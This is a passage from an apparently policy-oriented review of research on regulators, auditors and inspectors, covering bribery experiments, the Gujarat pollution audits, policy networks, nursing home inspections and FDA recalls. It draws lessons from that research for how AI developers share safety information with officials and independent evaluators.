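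If repeated meetings build trust, they might also make people more honest. Economists test this by having volunteers play the cheap-talk game that Crawford and Sobel analysed, in which a sender knows a fact and may lie about it to a receiver.

When people play such a game once, they are more honest than the theory predicts. In the earlier experiments described in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* (2025), senders revealed less when their interests diverged further from the receiver's, as Crawford and Sobel predicted, but they still revealed more than they should in equilibrium, while also exaggerating. Senders usually had to choose from a fixed set of messages, which might have encouraged the exaggeration, but people who could write in their own words behaved in much the same way.

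Wilson and Vespa (2020), in *Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future*, studied the same kind of communication in an ongoing relationship. As in the reporting model, repetition ought to help, and honesty was an equilibrium of their repeated game. In their *Online Appendix to Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future* (2019), they prove that participants who keep changing partners cannot sustain full and efficient honesty through one natural kind of threat, in which a single lie spreads distrust from person to person.

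Yet the ongoing relationships mostly produced what economists call babbling, in which the sender's message is unrelated to the truth and the receiver ignores it. This surprised Wilson and Vespa, who traced it to a failure to agree on how to divide the gains. Honesty increases the pair's total gains, but the receiver may take most of them. Where participants agreed on an "information rent", a payment that gives the sender a share of the gains, senders told the truth.

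In the reporting model, v is the assumed value to the developer of the official's cooperation in each period. Wilson and Vespa's result suggests that two parties can deal with each other for a long time without settling what v is. In return for early warnings, a developer might want technical advice or a quick answer on whether a safeguard is good enough. If the engineer who phones about the switched-off log gets only a longer list of questions, her employer has little reason to let her phone again.

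Regular meetings on their own therefore look less valuable than the Nanchang results might suggest. The Chinese managers could easily return a favour because each had customers, suppliers or advice to offer. Information flows mostly from developers to officials, so an official may have to think harder about what he can properly give back.

### Rotating officials in a bribery game

People in fixed pairs can cooperate very well when their cooperation harms everyone else. In 1998, the German federal government issued a directive to rotate staff in posts vulnerable to corruption. In *Staff Rotation*, Abbink (1999) tested the idea with a game at the University of Bonn.

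One player, acting as a firm, could offer the other, acting as an official, a bribe of up to 9 talers, the game's currency. Making an offer cost the firm 2 talers. If the official accepted, she received three times the amount offered. She then chose between an honest decision, which paid both players 36 talers, and one that paid the firm 56 and the official 30 but took 3 talers from each of the 16 other people in the session. Each accepted bribe carried a 0.3 percent chance that both players would lose all their earnings and have to stop playing. The instructions never mentioned bribery.

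The comparison data came from an earlier experiment by Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner, in which 18 pairs played 30 rounds without changing partners. Abbink recruited 54 new participants and changed their partners at random every round.

| | Fixed pairs | Partners change every round | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average bribe offered | 2.93 talers | 1.65 talers | −44% |
| Decisions that harmed the other participants | 43.3% | 14.3% | −67% |

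With rotation, firms offered less, and officials who accepted a bribe were less likely to do what the firm wanted. Abbink's *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*, the later journal version, reached the same conclusion. The samples were small, and the two arrangements ran in separate experiments. Each firm also met only three different officials, so complete rotation might have a larger effect, although participants didn't know the number was so small.

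Later experiments have mostly confirmed the effect on officials, but their results for firms differ. Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, found that officials in both countries were less likely to reciprocate a bribe when they played with strangers, and that German participants acting as firms offered fewer and smaller bribes. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed to reciprocate bribes. Rotation did not change the proportion of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted a smaller share of the bribes and so made fewer harmful decisions.

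Abbink's fixed pairs cooperated, while Wilson and Vespa's participants often failed to, possibly because a bribe settles how to divide the gains. If the firm sent 6 talers and the official made the harmful decision, both ended the round with 48. Offers from fixed pairs bunched at 6 talers, and this peak almost disappeared when partners rotated. The explanation is tentative because the two games differ in many other ways. If it is right, corrupt exchanges may be easier to arrange than honest ones, because money is easy to divide.

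The bribery game tests only part of the case for rotation. The official in it never needs to learn anything from the firm, so a new official is as well informed as an old one. Abbink acknowledged that his data left out the drawbacks of rotation, including the loss of officials who know their current cases well. So his game can't show whether the benefit of fewer corrupt decisions would outweigh the loss of voluntary reports at a real agency that rotates its staff.

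### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Unlike Abbink's officials, private auditors often depend on the firms they audit for their jobs. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied how much this dependence matters in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in India.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to have an annual environmental audit. Auditors visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and send a report to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. Under the rules, an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

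Even so, the regulator, the plants and the auditors all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000. Auditors were therefore probably skipping some measurements and making up the numbers. If so, nobody had the true figures, which is worse than an auditor withholding a bad result from the regulator.

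The researchers took all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and left about half of them under the old system. For the others, they made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- They sent staff from engineering colleges, unannounced, to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
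- In the second year, they paid auditors for accuracy. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers later extended the repeat measurements to some plants under the old system, which showed how inaccurate its reports were. Auditors reported that 93 percent of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59 percent of the repeat readings were above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19 percent of the repeat readings.

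The repeat readings showed no such cluster in true pollution, which ruled out two explanations other than dishonesty. The cluster alone could not rule them out, because it might also have appeared if plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, or if a captured regulator had set the limit to suit them.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. The improvement therefore can't be explained by better auditors signing up for the new system.

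Duflo and colleagues relate this to work by Bazerman and others, who argued that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat auditors evidently could change their behaviour quickly. But random assignment had also sent many of them to plants they may not have known, so the experiment doesn't show that auditors with close ties to a client can stay impartial.

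Plants responded to the more honest reports by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants in the control group. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. A few extremely dirty control plants account for part of this difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14.

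The dirtiest plants had the most to fear, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, about one plant in ten had its water or electricity cut off at least once as a punishment. An honest report to a body that cannot impose penalties, such as AISI, might not have the same effect.

### Why the four changes are hard to separate

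The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They had too few plants to test every change separately, and they expected some changes to fail on their own. If plants could still choose their auditor, repeat checks would do little, because auditors known for leniency would still win business. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could take both the higher fee from the central fund and a bribe from the plant.

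The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it began a year later. Reported pollution at these plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus started. The bonus probably helped, but it began at all of these plants at once, so another change at the same time could have caused the jump.

The most important question for informal relationships is whether auditors were dishonest because they knew the plant or because the plant paid them. Random assignment separated plants from auditors they knew, and central payment removed the plant's control over the auditor's income. An auditor who had known a plant manager for years might also have reported honestly if someone else had paid the fee and checked the readings. False reports were common even though the old rules already limited an auditor to three years with a plant, which suggests that long relationships were not the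 main problem.

A private AI evaluator that takes no fee from a developer can still face a similar conflict, because the developer can invite a different evaluator next time if it dislikes the conclusions. The closest equivalent of the Gujarat reform would be to have someone other than the developer choose the evaluator, pay for the work and guarantee access.

Such a reform would be easier with the industry's consent. 3ie, which helped fund the Gujarat study, attributes part of the study's influence to broad agreement among companies, auditors and officials that the old system was failing. The regulator itself had asked for help, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account by J-PAL, the network the researchers belonged to.

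Repeat checks would be the hardest part to copy in AI evaluation. The engineering colleges could return to the same chimney or drain and measure the same pollutants with the same equipment. A second AI evaluator would need the same version of the model with the same safeguards, and to check internal use it would also need the company's logs. The developer controls all of these, so an independent check would depend on the same voluntary access as the original evaluation unless a regulator could require the developer to provide access.

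## Surveys of trust and information exchange among officials and stakeholders

Political scientists have surveyed officials and companies with conflicting interests about what they tell each other, which none of those experiments measured. Most of these surveys are about environmental policy, where farmers, chemical companies, campaigners and ministries argue over rules that could cost some of them a lot of money. The researchers did not decide who met whom, so a link between contact and openness is harder to interpret than it was in Nanchang.

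### From questionnaire to network

In a typical survey, each participant in a policy field names the others it trusts or exchanges information with. Researchers count each answer as a tie between two participants and use a statistical model to find out what makes a tie more likely.

*Information Exchange in Policy Networks* (Leifeld and Schneider, 2012) uses a survey of organisations involved in West German policy on toxic chemicals. About 100,000 chemicals were on the world market, but the law that West Germany adopted in 1980 controlled only new ones, as the chemical industry wanted. Schneider sent a questionnaire to 47 organisations in the winter of 1984–85, and 40 replied. The analysis kept the 30 that at least one other organisation had called influential. They included six federal ministries, the chemical industry association, the chemical workers' union and Friends of the Earth.

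The questionnaire asked each organisation to list those with which it regularly exchanged information about chemicals control. Leifeld and Schneider treated the answers as political exchange. Separate questions asked where the organisation got and sent scientific and technical information. A technical tie counted only if the sender and the receiver both reported it.

Each of the 30 organisations could name 29 others, so 870 ties were possible. About 39 percent of the possible political ties existed, but only 7 percent of the technical ones, partly because only technical ties had to be confirmed.

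The 870 ties are not independent, because a ministry and a company that both talk to the same research institute are more likely to talk to each other. An ordinary regression would treat the ties as independent, so Leifeld and Schneider used an exponential random graph model, which estimates the chance of each tie given the rest of the network. The results come as odds, meaning the chance that a tie exists divided by the chance that it doesn't. For a pair with a 7 percent chance of a tie, raising the odds by 17 percent raises the chance to only about 8 percent.

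### Shared committees and shared preferences

Most earlier studies found that organisations share information with others that want the same things. Leifeld and Schneider measured how far each pair of organisations agreed on six disputed issues, such as whether the law should cover chemicals already on sale. When they considered agreement alone, pairs that agreed more exchanged more political information, but not more technical information.

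Adding other explanations, including how many policy committees the two organisations both sat on, shrank the link between agreement and political exchange by more than half, and the link was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Circumstance, with the others held constant | Odds of political exchange multiply by | Odds of technical exchange multiply by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The two share one more committee | 1.36 | 1.17 |
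| The first considers the second influential | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| The second is a government body | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Both are interest groups | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| The same kind of tie already runs the other way | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| The two agree more on policy, by one point on a scale from 0 to 4.9 | 1.07 (could be chance) | 0.95 (could be chance) |

Pairs of organisations that shared 2.4 more committees than others, a difference of one standard deviation, had about twice the odds of political exchange. Pairs whose preferences agreed more by one standard deviation had about 8 percent higher odds.

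On this evidence, shared meeting places mattered much more than shared preferences. Leifeld and Schneider argue that finding a contact and deciding whether to believe them takes time and money, and that people who already sit on a committee together have done most of this work. They took committee membership from documents, so these figures don't depend on respondents' memories of their meetings.

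The comparison probably overstates the effect of committees. A ministry may have invited organisations that it already talked to. Organisations with similar views may also have joined the same committees, in which case some of the effect that the model estimates for committees comes from those shared views.

Organisations were far more likely to send technical information to those that sent some back. This fits Wilson and Vespa's laboratory result, in which senders told the truth when they got a share of the gains. The pattern could also arise because two organisations working on the same substance have a lot to write to each other about.

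Leifeld and Schneider also warn of a drawback to the committees, which is that a well-connected coalition can steer policy in its own favor, as they say happened in German chemicals regulation in the early 1980s. They suggest that a government could support civil society groups that can't afford a place in the inner circle, but add that the subsidies might cost more than they are worth. Ayres and Braithwaite's tripartism has a similar purpose, but it would give a civil society group legal rights as well as a seat.

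Leifeld and Schneider also doubt that committees matter as much in countries with a more adversarial style of politics, such as the United States. Carpenter, Esterling and Lazer (2004), in *Friends, brokers, and transitivity*, analysed more than 40,000 pairs of lobbyists, government agencies and congressional staff who worked on American health and energy policy in the 1970s. Those with similar preferences did communicate more, but a lobbyist's decision to inform another also depended heavily on their relationships with the same third parties.

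*The Formation of Policy Networks* (König and Bräuninger, 1998) studied four networks in German labour policy. Leifeld and Schneider count it among the studies that found an effect of similar preferences. König and Bräuninger suspected that shared committees also made contact more likely, but did not test this explicitly. Some of the disagreement between these studies may therefore come from differences in what they measured.

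### A programme that brought the parties together

If meeting places matter, a government might increase information sharing by creating them. The US Environmental Protection Agency's National Estuary Program is a large attempt to do this. It brings together agencies, businesses, scientists and environmental groups with conflicting interests in an estuary (where a river meets the sea) and tries to get them to agree on a plan.

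*Building Consensual Institutions* (Schneider, Scholz and colleagues, 2003) compares networks in estuaries that belonged to a federal programme with those in similar estuaries that did not, and argues that such a programme can help local networks develop. This fits the Nanchang experiment, in which many managers kept meeting after the experiment's programme ended.

The estuary comparison is weaker evidence because nobody assigned estuaries to the programme at random. Places where officials already got on with local businesses may have been more likely to join. Still, the study has a comparison group, whereas a survey of participants alone can't show what their contacts would have been without the programme.

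More contact may also fail to change what people do. Lubell (2004), in *Collaborative Environmental Institutions*, noted that few analyses had shown collaborative institutions to increase cooperation, and that critics dismissed them as all talk. He surveyed more than 800 people in coastal watersheds with and without a collaborative programme, and measured consensus and cooperation separately. The distinction also matters for AI, because a developer and an official could come to agree about a model's risks without the developer sharing any more test results.

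### Trust between opponents

People can exchange information without trusting each other, but trust matters more when they can't check what they receive. Leach and Sabatier (2005), in *To Trust an Adversary*, examined what produces trust among people who negotiate face to face for years. They studied watershed partnerships, in which landowners, environmentalists and officials try to agree on how to manage a river and the land that drains into it.

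Leach and Sabatier compared explanations of trust from rational-choice theory with explanations from social psychology. A rational negotiator might trust a partnership because it has a record of producing agreements that everyone can accept. Psychologists would expect people to care at least as much about whether the process is legitimate and fair. Leach and Sabatier found that perceived fairness explained trust better than the record of agreements did. Overall, the psychological explanations did at least as well as the rational-choice ones.

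The reporting model doesn't include fairness, so in it a developer would be equally willing to report to any official who offered the same benefits. If Leach and Sabatier are right, how the official treats people also matters, independently of those benefits. An official might keep the engineer's trust even when he can't give her employer the answer it wants, provided that he told her beforehand who would read her account, showed it to no one else, and treated other developers the same way.

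This comparison may be biased toward fairness, though, because the same people judged the process and reported their trust. Someone who is generally content with a group will probably rate it well on both. People may also judge a process to be fair because they already trust those who run it.

Trust was higher in small, stable groups and in groups with clear rules for making decisions. The reporting model also predicts that stability helps, but an agency can probably provide clear rules more easily than stable staff. For example, it could write down what happens to a tentative finding after an engineer reports it by phone, so that a new official could follow the same procedure.

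Shared beliefs about policy also predicted trust. So did political stalemate, perhaps because neither side could expect to win alone. Participants trusted each other less if they were prone to what Leach and Sabatier call "devil-shift", the belief that one's opponents have more power than one's allies. An engineer who thinks regulators are looking for an excuse to shut her company down might distrust them in a similar way.

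The most surprising result was that people who belonged to more voluntary associations were no more trusting, and on some measures less so. Theories of social capital usually predict that they would be more trusting. But belonging to an association doesn't mean someone knows the other people in the partnership, so this is a rather indirect test of Coleman's argument about closed networks.

Members of small groups can also trust each other because difficult people are absent. *Collaborative public management and democracy* (Leach, 2006) assessed a random sample of 76 partnerships in California and Washington State against democratic ideals such as inclusiveness and transparency, and found that some were exclusionary. A survey of such a partnership's members could record high trust, even though the people it excluded might have described it very differently.

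### Familiarity and shared beliefs

People might trust an official because they trust most people, because the official has reason to behave well, or because the official shares their beliefs. *Familiarity breeds trust* (Lubell, 2007) combined these explanations in a mail survey of farmers about agricultural water policy. Farmers often have to decide whether to believe an agency that might restrict what they do on their land, so their position is closer to an AI developer's than that of respondents in most of the other surveys.

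The second explanation, from the political scientist Margaret Levi, is that trust depends on how burdensome it is to deal with someone and what protections there are against being cheated. The third comes from the Advocacy Coalition Framework, developed by Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith, in which people who share basic beliefs about a policy work together against those who don't.

Lubell found that farmers' trust was closely related to their beliefs about how the people and organisations in water policy behaved. An agency might therefore be able to build trust by changing its own behaviour, which is easier than changing a farmer's character or politics. The relationship may also run the other way, since a farmer who already trusts the agency may judge its behaviour more favourably when asked about it.

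Familiarity doesn't always increase trust. *Foundational Conditions Enabling Participatory Riverine Management*, a preprint on river management in two American states with different geography and regulation, reports that stakeholders' ratings of familiarity often ran contrary to their ratings of trustworthiness, shared vision and competence. Getting to know someone can reveal that they are unreliable, which would be useful for an official to learn about a developer, even though it would appear in a survey as a loss of trust.

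### Closed groups and well-connected brokers

The theory of closed networks and the theory of brokers make different predictions about who will cooperate. *Do Networks Solve Collective Action Problems?* (Scholz, Berardo and Kile, 2008) illustrates the difference with two imaginary organisations, A and B, each with three contacts in a field of seven.

A's contacts all know each other, so if one of them cheats A, the others will soon hear about it. A can therefore rely on promises within its group, but it hears nothing from outside because none of its contacts knows the remaining three organisations. B's contacts don't know each other, but between them they know everyone else. B is on 80 percent of the shortest routes between other organisations, so it hears from the whole field, though nobody else can tell B if a contact is cheating.

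Scholz and colleagues surveyed 508 people in 22 American estuaries to test whether organisations collaborated more when their position gave them an advantage in credibility (trusting others to keep their promises) or in search (finding out what others were planning). Those with the advantage in search collaborated more. The main obstacle in these estuaries therefore seems to have been finding out others' plans rather than fear of broken promises.

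Their own example of collaboration helps explain why. A town plans a wastewater plant while another agency plans to restore a wetland nearby. If they talk, the town can use the wetland to help treat its water, and neither has to admit to anything embarrassing. By contrast, the engineer who found the switched-off log already knows whom to call, but she worries about what he might do with the information.

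Berardo and Scholz (2010), in *Self-Organizing Policy Networks*, hypothesized that the choice between these two kinds of network depends on risk. They expected people to seek well-connected partners like B when cooperation is fairly safe, because such partners give them access to more information. If a partner could do them serious harm by defecting, people would prefer closed groups like A's, in which contacts are mutual and everyone can watch everyone else.

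Berardo and Scholz studied estuaries that were newly developing policy fields, where they expected low risks. *The evolution of self-organizing communication networks in high-risk social-ecological systems* (Berardo, 2014) notes that more bridging ties did form in such fields. This supports the low-risk half of the hypothesis, but sharing adverse information falls under the high-risk half.

*Policy Coordination in an Ecology of Water Management Games*, a study of water policy around San Francisco Bay, provides some evidence for the high-risk half. Closed patterns of ties departed furthest from what its statistical models predicted, which is consistent with the idea that closure helps people who might otherwise cheat each other. The study also found that federal and state agencies and collaborative institutions that crossed geographic boundaries did much of the coordinating. So closed groups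 and organisations that connect them can exist in the same field.

If the hypothesis holds for AI, safety staff would share their worst news with a small group of mutual acquaintances and everything else with a wider network, so the worst news would reach the fewest people. A private evaluator that connects several developers might learn a lot about testing methods but miss an incident that two friends had discussed by phone.

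Overlapping contacts may also bring information sooner. Most of what they tell a lobbyist is repetition, but according to Scholz and colleagues, Carpenter, Esterling and Lazer explain that repetition makes her more likely to hear news in time to use it. For an official trying to learn about an incident within hours, three acquaintances at the same developer could be more useful than one at each of three developers. One at each would be more useful if he wanted to know whether a problem was common across the industry.

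Brokers are probably most valuable where political divisions are deepest. In *Information exchange in governance networks*, Angst and Brandenberger (2022) observe that such divisions often impede information exchange, and ask who still passes information between the divided groups. An evaluator that both AI developers and their critics respect might act as a broker between them.

### Whether cooperation came first

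Trust may be a result of successful cooperation as well as a cause. *Are trust and social capital the keys to success?* (2005) examines how trust relates to results in 76 watershed partnerships in California and Washington. It measures results by the extent of agreement, the implementation of projects and the satisfaction of stakeholders. Satisfaction is the least useful measure because it is another opinion from people who may simply like the group. Outsiders can check whether a project exists, but a link between trust and completed projects still wouldn't show which caused the other, since people who have restored a stream together may trust each other because the work went well.

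The same difficulty affects the results on brokers. A well-connected organisation may collaborate more because it hears about more opportunities, or it may have made its contacts by collaborating. In Germany, too, organisations may have rated others as influential because they were already in touch with them, as Leifeld and Schneider acknowledge.

Surveying the same people repeatedly could show whether trust rose before or after information began to flow. For AI, researchers could survey a developer and a new evaluator before their first round of testing together, then again after their first disagreement, when the developer has a reason to become less open. They would also have to keep surveying people who left, or the later surveys would include only the relationships that had survived.

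### Ties that may not carry bad news

The German questionnaire asked organisations whom they exchanged information with, but did not distinguish information that helped the sender from information that harmed it. The chemical industry association could truthfully have named every ministry as a regular contact even if it had sent them only favourable studies. Leifeld and Schneider expected much of the technical information to favour the sender, since interest groups use it to persuade officials and opponents. These groups can choose what to show, like the salesman in Milgrom's model.

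This limits what we can infer about candour from the results on committees. Each shared committee made it more likely that two organisations exchanged technical information, but the extra information could have been an unfavourable toxicity test or a position paper already in circulation. The higher odds for government bodies are ambiguous in the same way, because organisations had a good reason to send favourable evidence to the people writing the law, whether or not they also disclosed problems.

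In a more direct survey of AI developers and officials, researchers could ask an official to recall the last serious problem he learned about from a developer, who told him, and whether he heard before the developer had a fix. They could put matching questions to the developer's staff and count only the cases that both sides confirmed, as Leifeld and Schneider did for technical ties. Respondents would need strong assurances of confidentiality. The official still couldn't report problems that nobody had told him about, so the researchers would need the developer's records to work out what share of its problems he had heard about.

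## Inspection and audit records: what happens when the same people keep meeting

Inspectors and auditors record what they find on each visit, so researchers don't have to rely on anyone's memory of who told whom. Sometimes a later event, such as a product recall, also shows what an inspector missed. Researchers have used such records to study whether organisations behave better after inspectors trust them, and whether a familiar inspector finds as many problems as a new one. The inspectors weren't assigned at random, so these studies are weaker evidence of causation than the Gujarat experiment, but they cover thousands of ordinary inspections, many by officials who could punish the violations they found.

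### Trust in Australian nursing homes

In 1987 the Australian government took over the inspection of nursing homes from the states. It set 31 standards for homes' results in areas such as health care, privacy and safety. At least two inspectors, one of them a trained nurse, spent an average of six and a half hours in each home. They rated each standard as met, needing action or needing urgent action, then discussed the ratings with staff and agreed on plans to fix any problems. Researchers followed 410 homes and interviewed their directors of nursing. Inspectors returned to 341 of them, mostly 18 to 20 months later.

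An inspector who trusts a manager may be easy to fool, but the manager may also try to live up to the trust. *Trust and Compliance* (Braithwaite and Makkai, 1994) found more support for the second. Nursing homes complied better after inspections in which managers believed that the inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. But inspectors trusted homes less if they seemed untrustworthy or at risk of slipping into poor care, so some of the managers who felt trusted were probably running homes with better prospects anyway. Braithwaite and Makkai recommend that regulators begin with dialogue and trust and turn to punishment if a company abuses that trust, much as in the enforcement pyramid.

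Makkai and Braithwaite (1996), in *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, give a better idea of how large such effects might be. They scored each home at two inspections by the number of standards it met, from 0 to 31, and estimated what predicted the second score, holding the first constant. They also asked inspectors how often they praised homes, for example by giving credit for improvements. Homes whose inspectors scored one standard deviation higher on use of praise met about 1.5 more standards at the second inspection. Directors' expectations of punishment had no detectable effect.

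Nursing home directors' overall opinion of how fairly inspectors had behaved didn't predict whether their homes improved, although it had a correlation of 0.54 with their satisfaction with the inspection system. Leach and Sabatier found that fairness explained trust among people negotiating over rivers, and the nursing home results suggest that fair treatment can please people without changing what they do. One aspect of fairness did predict improvement, namely the director's sense that inspectors had listened and that her views had influenced the ratings.

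Another possible explanation for this last result is that a director who influences the ratings may just be talking the inspectors into higher ones. Makkai and Braithwaite acknowledge this, but they point out that when independent inspectors rated the same 50 homes, their scores agreed very closely, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.96. Persuasive directors would presumably have caused more disagreement. The same worry applies to praise, since inspectors who praise more readily may also give higher ratings.

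### Openness with inspectors

*Why Openness with Health Inspectors Pays* (Rickwood and Braithwaite, 1994) is the nursing-home study closest to information sharing. It relates compliance in the 410 homes to the quality of the information that inspectors obtained. Good homes were typically more open than poor ones. Rickwood and Braithwaite also concluded that openness helped homes improve, because inspectors could use what they learned to help raise the quality of care. Inspectors were also less likely to conclude that an open home was covering something up.

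In the reporting model, both of these benefits are part of v, the value of the official's cooperation. But good homes also have less to hide, so the general pattern is weak evidence of whether openness would benefit a home with one very bad secret. The engineer's employer is in that position when she finds the switched-off log.

A hostile relationship doesn't guarantee strict enforcement either. *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) describes an inspection of an American nursing home after a paramedic complained that two nurses had stood waiting for the ambulance instead of resuscitating a man in cardiac arrest. The man died. The inspectors found rodent droppings, a month without medication records, and blank record sheets that a doctor and a pharmacist had signed in advance. They thought the home should probably close. But a lawyer in another case had recently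 given them a gruelling time, and they took only weak action because they didn't want to go through that again. Someone who saw only the enforcement record might have concluded that the inspectors were too friendly with the home.

In their fieldwork on mining in New South Wales, Gunningham and Sinclair found problems with both friendly and hostile relationships between inspectors and companies. The state's mines inspectorate traditionally advised and persuaded companies, but after a disaster, political pressure led it to adopt a much tougher approach based on deterrence. They judged that the old approach could lead to regulatory capture and that the new one could be just as counterproductive. Inspectors and mining companies deal with each other constantly, and they need some trust to do so constructively.

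### What environmental inspectors and facility staff say

American environmental inspectors and the people they inspect mostly say that they get on well. In *Perceptions of the Regulated Community in Environmental Policy*, Pautz interviewed nearly two dozen staff at facilities in Virginia, including prisons, landfills and dry cleaners. 86 percent described their dealings with inspectors as positive, but only about 70 percent said that they trusted the inspectors, so some apparently got on with inspectors they did not trust. *Trust Between Regulators and the Regulated* (Pautz, 2009) covered inspectors as well as facility staff. Over 90 percent were positive about their interactions, and people in both groups said that they trusted the other side.

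A much larger survey, *State environmental regulators*, covered more than 1,200 officials across the United States. Their trust in the people they regulated was associated with cooperative behaviour, respect, requests for help and information sharing. This may be partly because inspectors come to trust managers who have already told them things. The survey can't show whether managers who feel trusted will then disclose more serious problems.

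People may also give researchers the answers that sound best. Pautz, Rinfret and Rorie (2016), in *Understanding the Regulatory Thicket*, tried to avoid this by asking about short invented situations with randomly varied details, so that people could react without revealing their own practices. The answers again suggested that cooperation is essential, but the two sides did not always see their interactions the same way. An official who believes a developer tells him everything should probably not assume the developer's staff would agree.

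### Auditors who return to the same factory

In 2012, private auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected standard for working conditions. A few weeks later, a fire killed hundreds of its workers. Locked emergency exits and barred windows, which clearly violated the standard, trapped some of them inside.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016), which cites this fire, examines why auditors miss or fail to report such problems. It covers nearly 17,000 audits of nearly 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries, all by one of the world's largest supply-chain auditing firms. The auditors checked whether factories met the labour standards of the brands that bought from them. They recorded fewer violations when the team included someone who had audited that supplier before, and when the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer. The payment finding fits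 the results from Gujarat.

Short and colleagues suggest two reasons why a returning auditor might record less. He has limited time and tends to recheck the areas where he found problems before, so he misses new ones elsewhere. He may also have become friendly with the managers and come to see things their way. Better training might broaden what he looks at, but it would not make him more willing to embarrass managers he likes.

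General auditing experience had the opposite effect from experience of a particular factory. Teams with less experience and less training recorded fewer violations. An experienced auditor may know, for example, how to tell that a factory employs children even when none are present during the audit. An agency worried about familiarity therefore has good reason to move its experienced staff between companies rather than replace them with beginners.

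Returning auditors may find fewer problems because factories have presumably fixed some of those uncovered by earlier audits. Comparing new and returning auditors at the same stage can account for much of this effect, but it can't rule out the possibility that a familiar auditor helps a factory improve faster. Another 2016 paper by Short and colleagues found that suppliers improved more when the monitoring programme signalled a cooperative approach, especially if the auditors were also highly trained.

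A returning auditor may also have stopped writing down trivial violations. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* cites earlier research on government inspectors, which found that new inspectors often record everything because they lack the confidence to judge which violations are dangerous. A falling count could therefore result from either better judgement or leniency.

### Return visits and recalls of medical devices

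The innocent explanation is that familiar investigators find less because less is wrong. If so, recalls should fall as the same investigators keep returning to a plant. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) tested this in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* by matching 4,767 US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections of medical-device plants between 2000 and 2006 with 2,863 product recalls. George Ball told *Today's Medical Developments* that earlier research had counted violations, which might fall because a plant had improved, whereas recalls are hard to manipulate.

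According to Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?*, the recall hazard (roughly the rate at which recalls occur) was 57 percent higher after an investigator's third inspection of a plant. Only 6 percent of the inspections were an investigator's third or later visit to the same plant, so this figure depends on a fairly small group.

Inspection results also became less informative about a plant's recall risk as the same investigator kept returning. The FDA classifies each inspection as needing no action, voluntary action by the company, or official action. In one model in the online appendix, at the baseline level of experience, a plant that needed no action had a 27 percent lower recall hazard than one that needed official action. The gap shrank to 14 percent after one more visit by the same investigator and disappeared after two.

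Ball and colleagues checked several other explanations. The FDA might have sent investigators back to plants that already had problems, but neither a plant's recent recalls nor its last inspection result predicted whether an investigator returned. Less competent investigators might have been more likely to revisit plants, but the pattern held after controlling for fixed differences between investigators.

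Returning investigators were also not noticeably less likely to conclude that a plant needed official action. In the supply-chain audits, returning auditors recorded fewer violations, whereas returning FDA investigators at the device plants were about as severe as before but worse at telling safe plants from unsafe ones. The FDA pattern looks more like complacency than favouritism, and Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017) reports that Ball also attributed the findings to complacency.

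However, companies usually start recalls themselves, so a recall is partly a voluntary disclosure. A manager on good terms with an investigator might admit to a fault that another manager would quietly fix, so some of the additional recalls may reflect candour. Candour could explain why there were more recalls, but it doesn't as easily explain why inspection results predicted them less well, whereas complacency explains both.

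The most useful result for anyone designing a relationship concerns investigators who returned after a colleague had inspected the plant in the meantime.

| Kind of return visit | Number of visits | Change in recall hazard with each additional visit of this kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same investigator had also made the previous inspection | 1,147 | 22% higher |
| A different investigator had made the previous inspection | 423 | 40% lower |

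Knowing a plant well therefore doesn't seem harmful in itself. An investigator who returns after a break may keep what he has learned but look more carefully, or he may read his colleague's report and realise what he had overlooked. Plants visited by several investigators may also differ from other plants in ways the model doesn't account for, so the 40 percent shouldn't be taken too literally.

INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017) estimates that rotating investigators would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20 percent. This estimate is projected from past records and leaves out the drawbacks of rotation, such as losing the tips that staff give only to inspectors they know. Alternating inspectors might work better than rotating them permanently. For instance, the official the engineer phoned could remain her contact at AISI while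 a colleague who didn't know her ran every other round of testing.

In these records, new inspectors seem to learn at least as much about factories and device plants as the inspectors they replace, which counts against the idea that long relationships mainly help officials get information. However, the evidence covers only what inspectors detect themselves, and not information that a developer volunteers, such as a private warning to an official.

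### Officials who hope to work in the industry

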